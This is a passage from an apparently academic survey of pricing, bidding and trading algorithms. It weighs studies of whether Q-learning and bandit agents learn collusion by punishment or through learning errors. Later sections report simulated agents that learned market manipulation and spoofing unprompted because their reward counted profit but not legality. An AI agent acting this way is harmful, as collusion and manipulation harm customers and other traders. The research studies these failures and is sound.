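A punishment meant to protect high prices should follow price cuts. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off aggressive price wars. This is odd because a seller earns more when its rival raises its price. In the market described above, if both sellers charge 1.78 and one raises its price to 1.93, the other's profit rises from 0.323 to about 0.397 for as long as the price difference lasts.

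Epivent and Lambin also found that agents can settle on outcomes that are worse for them than competition and then punish departures from those outcomes. Each agent may still be playing a best response, because moving to a better price on its own would start a price war. The punishment then sustains an outcome that neither agent would choose if it could compare the alternatives.

Responding to an earlier version of this work, Calvano and colleagues pointed out that a grim trigger also punishes price rises, so this behaviour is compatible with genuine collusion. But they called it puzzling that agents would learn it by trial and error. Perhaps the agents have learned to coordinate on a particular pair of prices, and any unfamiliar pair, whether higher or lower, leads to a period of low prices before they return to the usual pair. If so, the price war still deters price cuts, but the agents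 respond in the same way to a threat to their profits and an opportunity to increase them.

### A test that only one seller passes

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, question whether the forced-deviation test identifies collusion at all. They reduced the choice of prices to two, the competitive price and the monopoly price, so that they could list every possible policy. In 1,000 simulations, about 53 per cent of the pairs ended up with policies that were not mutual best responses. Only about 43 per cent reached a mutual best response that included a punishment. Yet both sellers charged the monopoly price about 75 per cent of the time, so punishment could not account for all of it.

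They also constructed a pair of policies that passes the test without being collusive. Suppose two sellers, A and B, both normally charge the high price:

| Previous round | A's next price | B's next price |
|---|---|---|
| **Both charged the high price** | High | High |
| **Only A charged the low price** | Low | Low |
| **Only B charged the low price** | High | High |
| **Both charged the low price** | High | High |

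If an experimenter forces A to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. A loses money overall, as it would if B were punishing it to protect a collusive arrangement. But A never responds when B cuts its price. B keeps its price high and earns 0.338 per round, though it could earn 0.368 by always undercutting A.

Forcing B to cut its price as well would reveal this, so the example is a good reason to test both sellers. However, it is unlikely to describe most of the original sessions with 15 prices. The two agents in each session started out alike, so the choice of which one to force was arbitrary. If a large share of the sessions had been one-sided, more than 5 per cent of the forced cuts would have been profitable.

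### Too slow for a firm to care

den Boer and colleagues' other main objection concerns time. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything that happens after round 165 contributes less than a thousandth of the total value of a seller's profits. The agents need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and they choose at random in almost all of the first 165. By the firm's own objective, the profits from collusion come far too late to matter.

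The early profits come from the menu of prices. Most of the 15 options are above the competitive price, so two sellers that choose at random earn 0.280 each, which already gives them half of the possible profit gain. With a menu centred on the competitive price, random choices would earn less than competitive pricing. But the menu does not explain the final profits well. When Calvano and colleagues extended it down to just below cost, the final profit gain was still above 60 per cent.

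A firm that changes its prices every few minutes would have a discount factor much closer to 1, which would give later rounds more weight. However, den Boer and colleagues found that Q-learning works less well with such a discount factor. In the two-price market, the share of pairs that learned to support high prices with mutually optimal punishments fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1.

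There are several possible ways around the delay. The agents begin to raise their profits long before their policies settle, and Frick's faster algorithm needs far fewer rounds. A firm could also train its agent in a simulation first. But den Boer and colleagues object that a firm can't learn from a simulation what its customers will pay, and agents trained with one rival coordinate badly at first with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new rivals, the profit gain initially fell from 85 to about 20 per cent.

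The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* adds that the experiment commits both firms to the same algorithm, with the same settings and starting time. It argues that this much synchronisation suggests the firms would need an explicit agreement. A firm might also do better with different software. In the 2022 version, den Boer and colleagues let Q-learning compete against Exp3, a bandit algorithm that gradually becomes more likely to choose prices that have earned more. They measured discounted profit from the start of learning, on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly. At a discount factor of 0.9999, a seller facing a Q-learner scored 0.62 with Exp3 and 0.49 with Q-learning. The Q-learner's score dropped from 0.49 to 0.26 when its rival switched to Exp3.

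These are strong objections to the idea that shops are likely to collude by accident if they install Q-learning. They matter less for whether an algorithm can discover a strategy that depends on its later payoff, because a slow simulation is as good evidence of that as a fast one. But they make it implausible that a live pricing agent of this kind could have learned its price wars from real customers alone.

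### How people punish

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared Q-learning agents with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is like a pricing game with two prices, in which cooperating means charging the high price and defecting means undercutting. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. If both defected, each earned 25. The researchers varied the reward for mutual cooperation and the discount factor, and combined earlier laboratory data with new sessions involving 240 participants.

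When the algorithms used the same learning settings as in the main pricing experiment, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions of the game, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. When the reward for mutual cooperation was 40 and the discount factor was 0.75, people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the algorithms less than 1 per cent. Algorithms that explored much more did slightly better than people in the versions most favourable to cooperation.

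People and algorithms also punished differently. The table shows what the most important strategies do after each possible result:

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the other player defected | Only this player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Grim trigger** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
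| **Win-shift-lose-shift** | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

In the versions of the game where cooperation was most attractive, tit-for-tat and the grim trigger accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of people's strategies. The algorithms also used tit-for-tat, but hardly ever the grim trigger. Their most common cooperative strategies were win-stay-lose-shift and win-shift-lose-shift, which people did not use in those versions.

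Two players using win-stay-lose-shift respond to a defection with one round of mutual defection and then cooperate again. This resembles the price wars of the Q-learning sellers, in which the agent that made the cut also lowered its price in the following round. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning agents in a simplified pricing market learned win-stay-lose-shift.

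Win-shift-lose-shift looks like punishment but does not deter cheating. Two players that use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so a bad round follows every good one whether or not anyone has cheated. If mutual cooperation earns each player 40, a player that defects when it was due to cooperate earns 50, then has the same bad round it would have had anyway. According to Kasberger and colleagues, agents learn the strategy by coincidence, when both happen to start cooperating after mutual defection at about the same time and the good result reinforces the choice. More exploration made the strategy less common.

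The experimental design partly explains the contrast with people. The human participants regularly met new partners, whereas each algorithm trained with only one. When the researchers rotated algorithms within larger groups, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and the grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. The form of punishment depended on the training conditions, so we can't treat it as a fixed difference between people and machines.

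### A deterrent without the aim of deterring

A person might start a price war to teach a rival not to undercut again, but the Q-learning sellers' policies can effectively deter undercutting without any such aim.

Suppose a seller has been charging 1.78 and its rival, which has just cut its price, will charge 1.54 in the next round. By the demand formula, the seller would earn about 0.194 in that round if it stayed at 1.78 and 0.250 if it also charged 1.54, so it does better to lower its price even if it ignores every later round. The rival expects a low price too, so it has the same reason to charge one. Both sellers can therefore charge low prices without either trying to change the other's behaviour.

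Q-learning also has no direct way to credit retaliation with deterring future price cuts. The value it stores for charging a low price after a rival's cut contains no separate estimate of how often the rival would cut if the seller didn't retaliate. If the rival learns to cut less often, the seller benefits mainly by earning more when it charges a high price, which raises the values of other cells in its table.

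An agent that punished in order to deter price cuts would need something like the ΔP of the animal experiments, which here would compare the chance of another cut if it retaliates with the chance if it doesn't. If it learned that the two chances were equal, it would stop retaliating for this purpose. It would also have no reason to start a price war after a rival raised its price, but Epivent and Lambin's agents did this.

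The sellers' restraint before any price war begins is the better evidence that they are sensitive to consequences. An agent that keeps its price at 1.78 passes up an immediate gain because price cuts during training led to situations with lower profits. Even this restraint becomes a habit once learning stops, because the values in the agent's table no longer change.

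## High prices that arise without a strategy

A seller that expects a price war has a reason not to undercut its rival. In other simulations, sellers keep their prices high without that reason, because they haven't learned that a price cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues call this spurious collusion, and reserve the word "genuine" for high prices that depend on sellers expecting retaliation. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey by the computer scientist Jason Hartline, similarly distinguishes algorithms that learn tit-for-tat from those that reach high prices "via statistical mistakes".

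### Demand estimates that leave out the rival

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt studied one such mistake in 2015. As Hansen and colleagues summarise their work, each of two sellers fits a straight line to its own prices and sales, as if it had no competitor, and charges the best price according to that line. Their prices can settle away from the competitive price, and whether they can reach collusive levels depends on which features of demand both sellers already know.

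The error can be large in the market of Hansen and colleagues, where a seller's sales equal 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × its rival's price. If the rival keeps its price at 0.40, the seller's sales are 0.72 − 0.9 × its own price, and its best price is 0.40. If the rival's price always happens to equal the seller's, the seller's records instead fit the line 0.48 − 0.3 × price, and its best price appears to be 0.80, the monopoly price. Cutting its price by 0.10 would increase its sales by 0.09 if the rival's price stayed the same. The seller estimates an increase of only 0.03 because, in its records, the rival's price fell by the same amount whenever its own did.

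### Experiments that fall into step

This error requires prices that move together, and two bandits can produce such prices without any contact. Hansen and colleagues used the rule described earlier, which adds a bonus to each price's average profit, with a larger bonus for prices the seller has charged less often. The rule is called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", because the total is a deliberately optimistic estimate, with only about a 1 in t chance of being too low in round t. The rule uses randomness only to break ties, so two sellers with the same records otherwise make the same choice.

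Suppose both sellers use UCB, profits contain no noise, and the only prices, as in the lucky bandit's market, are 0.40 and 0.80. Each seller again earns 0.144 when both charge 0.40 and 0.192 when both charge 0.80. When one undercuts the other, it earns 0.240 and its rival earns nothing. UCB tries each price once before it repeats either.

If the sellers try the prices in the same order, both make the lucky bandit's mistake and favour the high price. Their records are then identical, so they always choose the same price. The formula for the bonus implies that they charge the low price in about a fifth of the first 10,000 rounds, but in only about half a per cent of the first 2 million.

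If the sellers try the prices in opposite orders, each records 0.240 for the low price and 0 for the high one, so each correctly rates the low price higher. But their records are again identical, so from then on they charge the same price. After nine more rounds at each price, the low price's average has fallen to 0.154 and the high price's has risen to 0.173. Hansen and colleagues proved that in both cases the sellers' prices match from the third round on and the share of low prices shrinks towards zero. Each seller could earn 0.240 by undercutting, but its records include at most one round in which it did so.

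Noise in profits breaks the pattern because it gives the sellers different records, so they experiment at different times. In simulations with 91 prices and 2 million rounds, the sellers ended up near the monopoly price when the noise was small and near the competitive price when it was large. When both sellers instead picked a random price in 1 per cent of rounds, prices were competitive at every noise level.

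Hansen and colleagues also looked for this pattern in the prices of 830 products on Amazon. The top two sellers charged more relative to other sellers where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews. Their prices also seemed to move together more, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't know which algorithms the sellers used or what their costs were, so this is only weak support.

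### Bandits that never see a rival's price

Suppose a seller's rival matches its price in a share s of rounds, whichever of the two prices the seller picks. The high price then averages 0.192 × s, and the low price averages 0.144 × s + 0.240 × (1 − s). The high price looks better, and the error arises, only if s is above five sixths. If the rival's choices are unrelated to the seller's, the low price always looks better in the long run.

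Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, call this matching "synchronicity". They studied pairs of bandits in games with the same structure as this example. The bandits never see a rival's price and have no information that a rival exists. Whether both come to prefer the high price for good depends on how random their choices are:

| Type of bandit | Example | Long-run preference for the high price |
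|---|---|---|
| **Always somewhat random** | Picks a random price in 1% of rounds, for ever | Never |
| **Randomness fades** | Tests prices at random for a while, then commits to the better one | Sometimes |
| **Deterministic** | UCB | Always, if the two bandits are identical |

The "never" applies to a broad class of algorithms, but Douglas and colleagues constructed an exception in which the probabilities never settle. A firm also has a reason to avoid permanent randomness, because it would keep paying for experiments after learning the answer.

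Two UCB sellers don't always collude if their exploration settings or starting times differ. When their exploration settings differed, 41.3 per cent of 73,000 simulated games ended in collusion. When one seller started up to 99 rounds before the other, 37.7 per cent of 71,000 games did. Two firms therefore don't need identical software to make this mistake, but small differences make the result very hard to predict.

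### Too little exploration

A bandit algorithm that tests prices and then commits to one can stop testing too early. If two such algorithms test for a single round, there is a one in four chance that both try the high price and keep charging it because they have no data on what the low price earns. Douglas and colleagues proved that the chance of collusion falls exponentially as the test gets longer.

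However, more exploration does not always prevent high prices. If the algorithms gradually reduce how often they choose prices at random, early competition produces many rounds in which both sellers charge the low price. These rounds reduce the low price's average earnings, so the high price may eventually look better. When the decline in random pricing is slow, Douglas and colleagues estimate that collusion is likely if sellers earn less than about a quarter as much when both charge the low price as when both charge the high price. In the example above, they earn three quarters as much, so such bandits would probably compete.

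Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied a more complicated market, where a few algorithms operate batteries and learn when to buy and sell. The algorithms earned high profits and quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration, rather than sophistication, could explain this, and that a regulator could correct it by intervening while the algorithms learn. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, add that the algorithms in this research keep too little information about the past to make threats, and don't reach high prices when they can explore fully.

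### Which values the algorithm revises

A seller that charged $7 while its rival charged $8 knows what it earned at $7. If it also knows how demand works, it can calculate what it would have earned at $6 or $9. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) tests how much this calculation matters. Two sellers offer identical products that cost $2 to make, the cheaper seller takes the whole market, and customers will pay up to $10. Neither seller values future profits or bases its price on past prices, so a threat of retaliation can't support high prices.

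These are the prices at which 100 simulations settled:

| Values revised after each round | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the price charged** | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| **Also others that conflict with the rule that higher prices never sell more** | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |
| **All prices, calculated exactly** | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

The first rule produces high prices because it preserves outdated estimates. The algorithm starts with an estimated value between 10 and 20 for every price, more than any seller can earn, so that it tries many prices. Whenever a rival undercuts a seller's price, the seller earns nothing and the algorithm lowers its estimate for that price by a tenth. An estimate that starts at 15 falls below 3.45 after 14 such rounds.

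In one simulation, both sellers settled on a price of 8.89, where each earned about 3.45. Either could have earned about 6.8 by charging slightly less, but by then each seller's stored value for every lower price was no higher than its current earnings. The learning rule updates a price's stored value only when the seller charges that price, so neither seller tried a lower price again.

In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), Asker and colleagues doubt that real firms would ignore so much information, since even a simple shopkeeper who sees sales at one price can infer something about sales at another. They found that with five sellers, prices seldom settled above the competitive level. When sellers valued future profits and could respond to past prices, even the most informed rule raised prices above the competitive level, though less than the first rule did. Comparisons with sellers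 that couldn't respond to past prices suggested that much of the increase had nothing to do with punishment, so the same high price can have both strategic and non-strategic causes.

### Separating the two kinds

Calvano and colleagues replied that the high starting values largely caused the high prices. With such values, an algorithm abandons each price that earns less than its estimate, and it stops exploring once a price no longer falls short. A standard textbook on reinforcement learning warns against this method in changing environments, and a market is such an environment while a rival is still learning. In Calvano and colleagues' own experiments, sellers without memory had priced competitively when they explored at random from neutral starting values.

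They tell the two kinds apart by combining those controls with the forced-deviation test. Collusion is spurious if prices stay high even when the algorithms lack memory or patience, and a forced price cut brings no punishment.

This is a sound method, but it doesn't show that spurious collusion is a minor problem. Asker and colleagues also added random exploration, for twice as long as their original algorithm took to settle, and it lowered prices only somewhat. Differences in starting values and in the amount of exploration may explain why the two groups disagree. A firm that chooses pricing software can't be sure that the software's designers got these settings right.

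### Agents that punish themselves

In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) trained Q-learning sellers that could see only their own previous price. They couldn't respond to each other, yet their prices and profits ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

When Courthoud forced one seller to cut its price, the rival did not respond. The first seller lowered its price further in the next round, earned less for a few rounds, and then went back to the high price. Its profit rose and then fell, as it would have if the rival had retaliated.

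The seller could learn that undercutting is safe only by departing from its usual policy twice in a row, first to cut its price and then to avoid the even lower price that normally follows. Late in training this almost never happens. If a seller picks a random price once in 1,000 rounds, it does so twice in a row about once in a million rounds.

This is collusion under a definition that only requires strategies to reward restraint and punish departures from it. But the seller is also missing an opportunity to earn more, which is characteristic of spurious collusion. When Courthoud retrained one seller while the other's policy stayed fixed, the retrained seller learned to exploit its rival and earned more. The original seller's policy takes account of what follows a price cut, but the policy itself causes the bad consequence. The forced-deviation test therefore has to establish who carries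 out the punishment, as well as whether the cut loses money.

Courthoud proposes retraining as a general test for collusion, because retraining changed nothing when the rival always charged the competitive price. Retraining also raised profits when the sellers could see each other's prices. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that such sellers lose only 0.2 per cent of the profit they could earn, although Courthoud's simulations used fewer prices and more similar products.

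### High prices without threats or mistakes

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found high prices that fit neither category. One of their two sellers uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much on average as any single fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. The other draws its price from the same probability distribution in every round, regardless of what its rival does, so it can't threaten its rival. The products are identical and cost nothing to make, customers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller takes the whole market, so the competitive price is close to zero.

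Suppose the second seller picks every price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the first seller charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p × (1 − p) on average. It earns the most, 0.25, by charging 0.50. The second seller then makes the sale in half of the rounds, at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125 on average. Customers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price, although one seller is choosing at random and the other is responding as well as it can.

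The second seller can do much better with a distribution that favours high prices. If it charges more than p with probability 0.37 / p, for every p from 0.37 up to almost 1, the first seller earns p × 0.37 / p = 0.37 at every price in that range. A tiny adjustment to the distribution then makes the first seller prefer a price near the top. The second seller undercuts that price often enough to earn about 0.37 as well. In numerical calculations by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the average price was about 74 per cent of the monopoly price.

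If the first seller's algorithm also has no swap regret, meaning that it couldn't have done better by replacing every use of one price with another, neither seller can gain in the long run by switching algorithms. When both sellers use algorithms with no swap regret, they end up at competitive prices, Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports. Aaron Roth, one of the researchers, told the magazine that a seller might choose a fixed pattern naturally: "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb." He added that this has not historically been illegal.

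Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects that this is not collusion, because collusion requires two sellers and only the one with the fixed distribution is behaving uncompetitively. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports a broader definition, under which persistently high prices from learning algorithms count as collusion. Hartline concedes that a regulator may struggle to distinguish a naive seller from one that is manipulating the market.

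The learner in this example is a better case of pursuing profit than the bandits that synchronize. Its high price is the right response to its rival's prices, and it would charge less if the rival did. The rival's policy doesn't respond to anything, so if anyone on that side is aiming for high prices, it is whoever chose the distribution.

### Selling seasons with a known end

Suppose two airlines each sell a limited number of seats before a fixed departure date. Neither can punish a price cut made in the last period before departure, so both should compete then. But if they will compete in the last period anyway, the threat of that competition can't deter a price cut in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so in theory they can't collude in any period.

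Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, simulated two such sellers over seasons of 20 periods and measured collusion on a scale similar to the profit gain, with a penalty for unequal gains. Sellers using deep Q-learning reached 0.23, while those using PPO, which adjusts the pricing policy directly, reached 0.43.

The deep Q-learning sellers raised their prices gradually during the season and cut them near the end. They seem to have been sensitive to consequences, because they undercut when rivals had little time left to retaliate. Unsold seats could also explain the cuts, since high early prices leave more seats to sell and make a late price cut more profitable. Prices followed a flatter path when Friedrich and colleagues removed the limit on seats, which fits this explanation.

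Friedrich and colleagues conclude that rewards and punishments sustain the high prices. The sellers' policies did respond to a rival's price cut with lower prices, and longer seasons, which leave more time for punishment, led to more collusion. But when the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the rival reacted only slightly, and over the season the seller neither gained nor lost from the cut. Such a weak deterrent probably explains only part of the high prices.

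### When better learning lowers the reward

Two UCB sellers that both charge 0.80 earn a third more than they would at the competitive price. Each could earn more by cutting its price, but if both learned this, they would end up back at the competitive price with lower profits. Their high profits therefore come from a failure to learn, not from a clever way of raising their proxy. Sellers in the study by Asker and colleagues also earn more when they learn poorly. They earn about 3.2 each at the median price when they revise only the value of the price they charged, and less than 0.1 when they revise the values of all prices correctly.

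An outcome that serves the reward therefore doesn't show that anything pursued that outcome. These sellers learn from their own actions in a market with a rival, yet they treat a correlation in their records as the effect of their own price. A recommender tuned on past data makes the same kind of error if it attributes clicks to a headline when they came from the headline's position at the top of the page.

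## Learning agents in auctions and securities trading

Traders with private information can profit by holding back, much as sellers can profit by not undercutting each other. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, let Q-learning agents trade in a simulated market and found that they learned to hold back. In some conditions this restraint depended on retaliation, and in others it came from a learning error, but the agents earned about the same profit either way.

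### Why informed traders hold back

Suppose a share usually costs $100, and two traders know it will be worth $112 at the end of the day. For every 1,000 shares they buy in total, the price they both pay rises by $1.

| | This trader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Both buy 4,000 shares** | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| **Both buy 3,000 shares** | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| **This trader buys 4,500, rival buys 3,000** | $20,250 | $13,500 |

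The competitive outcome is for each trader to buy 4,000 shares, because neither can gain by changing only its own order. Each would earn an eighth more if both bought only 3,000, but each would then have a reason to buy more.

In the simulation, a new asset is on sale in every round, and both agents know its value. Noise traders buy and sell it at random. Other investors ignore news about its value and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the agents' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed which. Each agent's reward is its trading profit. Neither agent can see the other's orders, and each bases its own on the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price.

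### The same profit from retaliation and from error

By the model's formulas, competition would earn each agent about 49 a round, and a perfect cartel about 55. The table compares two experiments that differed only in the amount of noise trading, which was 1,000 times larger in the second:

| | Little noise trading | Heavy noise trading |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit per agent** | about 54 | about 54 |
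| **After one agent makes a forced aggressive trade** | Both trade aggressively in the next round and earn less than usual | The other agent doesn't react |
| **Effect of a lower discount factor** | Profits fall | Hardly any |
| **Who loses the 108** | Investors who ignore news | Those investors (88) and noise traders (20) |

When there was little noise, the agents used a price-trigger strategy. In the example above, the price should be $106 if both traders hold back, so a price of $107.50 is evidence that one of them bought too much. The simulated agents ignored small deviations in the price but responded to larger ones with a short spell of aggressive trading. When Dou and colleagues stopped the agents from observing the previous price, the extra profit disappeared.

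This strategy requires a price that reveals the agents' orders, and heavy noise trading hides them. A shortage of investors who ignore news has a similar effect, because the market maker then focuses on working out the asset's value from the orders, and informed traders must keep their orders small to avoid revealing what they know.

When the price reveals too little, bad luck leads both agents to place small orders, which happen to benefit them both. If random orders move the price by $8, the profit on 4,000 shares changes by $32,000, but the profit on 3,000 shares changes by only $24,000. An unlucky day therefore reduces profit more on a large order. After such a day, the agent's estimate for the large order drops and the agent stops placing it, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky day raises the estimate only temporarily, because the agent keeps placing the order and later results correct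 the estimate.

A higher learning rate makes this error worse because it gives more weight to the latest result. In another experiment, the agents could choose their own learning rates, and they sometimes settled on crude learning even though either could have gained by switching to a more careful method. This choice could be tacit collusion or another learning error, and the higher joint profit alone isn't enough to tell which.

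The retaliation may be left over from an earlier stage of training, rather than having started as a deterrent. Dou and colleagues suggest that large orders look best at first, while both agents are still trading at random. As the randomness fades, both place large orders, the price moves a long way, and the agents learn that this situation is unprofitable. They then switch to small orders after a normal price, because large ones lead to that situation. After an extreme price, they keep placing large orders, which looks like punishment.

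### Further tests of retaliation

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran paired copies of a similar market with the same random events, and forced one agent to trade aggressively in only one copy. At an ordinary noise level, the Q-learning agents' restraint was 86 per cent of the way from the competitive level to that of a cartel. Yet the other agent never reacted to the forced trade, which gained 23 per cent of a round's competitive profit. Agents that valued only immediate profit held back even more, so the threat of retaliation can't explain the restraint. The restraint disappeared when the agents could also update their estimates for orders they hadn't placed.

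The other agent responded at low noise, but too weakly to make the aggressive trade unprofitable. This counts against the price-trigger explanation, although the difference may arise because the basic market in this study has no investors who ignore news.

A small language model reached cartel profits in another way. Tran and Yu trained it by reinforcement learning against copies of itself, and it earned 1.15 times the competitive profit by always ordering exactly the number its prompt gave as the asset's value. It followed the same rule when it traded alone. With half as much noise trading, the same orders would be more aggressive than competitive ones, so the high profit depended on the rule happening to suit the market.

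The best evidence of punishment comes from a task like that of RBC's Aiden, an agent that trades a client's shares in small steps. In Koulouris and Campajola (2026), *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, two agents each sell 100 shares over ten steps. Each sale lowers the price for both, so each agent has an incentive to sell before the other does. Neither sees the other's trades, but both see the price history. All ten trained pairs learned to sell more slowly than in competition, which reduced both agents' costs.

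The researchers then forced one agent to open with a trade that would have been profitable if the other had ignored it. In every pair, the other agent sold faster over the next four steps, and the first agent lost more from this than it had gained from its opening trade. The agent that retaliated earned about as much as it would have by not reacting, but it could have earned more with a milder response. Koulouris and Campajola interpret the retaliation as punishment. But punishment is a strange choice for an agent that maximises only its own revenue, because its memory resets after ten steps and a reputation for toughness can't help it in the next sale. The agent may simply not have learned the best response. The simulation also had almost no random price movement, which makes a rival's trades unusually easy to detect.

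### Low bids in first-price auctions

Learning bidders can also bid below the competitive level, which reduces the seller's revenue. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the second-highest bid. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning agents bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each, with bids from 0.05 to 0.95. The competitive bid is 0.95 in both formats. After up to a million auctions, average revenue was 0.95 in the second-price format and 0.24 in the first-price format.

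The bidders have no memory of earlier auctions except their estimates of what each bid is worth, so they can't follow a rule that punishes the other for bidding higher. Suppose both bid 0.20 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. If one raises its bid to 0.25, it always wins and earns 0.75, while the other earns nothing and starts to try other bids. Once both bid 0.25, each earns only 0.375 on average. Both still have a higher estimate for 0.20 from when they both bid it, so they tend to return to it.

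In a second-price auction, raising a winning bid does not change what the winner pays as long as the rival's bid stays the same, so the winner has no reason to lower its bid again. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it profits most by barely outbidding its rival. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations, including a lack of exploration. First-price bids stayed low even over 100 million auctions in which the bidders never stopped experimenting.

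Feedback about the winning bid made the first-price auction competitive. Given the lowest bid that would have won, a bidder can calculate what every bid would have earned. When its rival bids 0.25, it calculates that 0.20 would have earned nothing and immediately lowers its estimate of what that bid earns. Google began to give bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display ad auctions to the first-price format. The reward was the same with and without the feedback, so the low bids without it came from the bidders' failure to learn what each bid would earn. These low bids are spurious collusion, although they benefit the advertisers the agents bid for.

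The figure of 0.24 is a poor forecast for real advertising auctions. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depend on the initial values in the bidders' tables. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) tested a wider range of settings and found hardly any difference between the formats when bidders used Q-learning. Second-price auctions earned more when bidders were bandit algorithms that used information about each auction. First-price auctions earned more when bidders only paced their spending, which is closer to the behavior of the auto-bidders described earlier.

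### Market manipulation that nobody programmed

In two simulations, learning traders made money by misleading others. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best of many candidate strategies, then mixes and mutates them. Each candidate was a list of 800 instructions to buy a share, sell a share or do nothing. Candidates received no information about the market and were scored on profit. The market contained 900 simple traders, many of whom bought when the price had been rising.

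After 1,500 generations, the best list bought heavily at the start and drove up the price. The trend-followers then kept it rising, and the list sold to them at a profit. The score did not penalise manipulation, and nobody had suggested it.

Mizuta also ran the search on prices that did not respond to the agent's trades, as when a firm tests a strategy on historical data. The best list then bought when the share was cheap. Only the search that could register the effects of its own trades found manipulation, so the comparison bears on whether acting in a market matters. But it was a single run in which every candidate faced the same market, and the winning list does not adapt, so it would probably fail in any other. Offline tuning could also lead to the same discovery, because records of a firm's own past trades could reveal how they moved prices.

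In spoofing, a specific kind of manipulation, a trader who owns shares places large orders to buy more, slightly below the current price, without wanting them filled. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids. The spoofer sells to them and cancels the buy orders. US law prohibits bidding with the "intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", and one 2020 case was settled for $920 million.

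*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) gave a Q-learning agent up to seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owned shares, whether it had unfilled orders and whether selling would meet its profit target. The agent could buy, sell, place a bid below the market price, refresh that bid, cancel it or wait. Its reward was trading profit minus a small fee for each request to the exchange, with no penalty for breaking the law. A separate program, trained on a hand-written spoofer, scored from 0 to 1 how closely the agent's behaviour resembled spoofing.

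| Trader | Average daily profit | Spoofing score |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written spoofer** | $48,627 | 0.84 |
| **Learning agent that can only buy, sell or wait** | $405 | 0.00 |
| **Learning agent with all six actions** | $61,764 | 0.76 |
| **The same, with reward reduced for spoofing** | $19,987 | 0.07 |

The agent's profits came mainly from ten traders that predicted prices from the waiting orders. It learned to spoof without being told to, although the available actions made this easier. Byrd had already checked that a hand-written policy could spoof profitably with the same actions, so the agent only had to combine them.

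This is a clearer proxy failure than collusion, at least for a firm that wants to obey the law, because the reward counted profit but left out legal risk. The strategy is also sensitive to consequences, since agents trained with a penalty mostly avoided it. But the penalty was based on a spoofing score, which is another proxy. The penalised agent still earned about 50 times as much as the one that could only buy, sell or wait, and the traders that read the waiting orders lost $86,130, compared with $1,776 against the simpler agent. Byrd attributes the extra profit to the agent's greater flexibility, but the agent could also have found a form of manipulation that the detector misses.

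### Learning agents in live trading

The evidence from live markets is more about adoption and possible risks than about what agents have learned to do. Dou and colleagues report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, and that Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said machines in high-frequency trading already showed cooperative behaviour without human input. Neither the approval nor the remark documents a case of learned collusion. Programs with fixed rules can also appear to cooperate, so Gensler's remark doesn't establish that the machines learned anything. In power trading, *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that real participants increasingly experiment with learned bidding strategies.

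Q-learning may also be unrepresentative of the software that firms use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) found little evidence that it is widespread in pricing, and Dou and colleagues caution that trading firms may use other methods. Their agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. The fastest would have taken more than three years at one round per second during normal trading hours.

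A learning error shared by many traders may be a more realistic concern than a price war, since real markets are noisy. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data or built on the same model may make the same mistakes, so their errors no longer cancel out.

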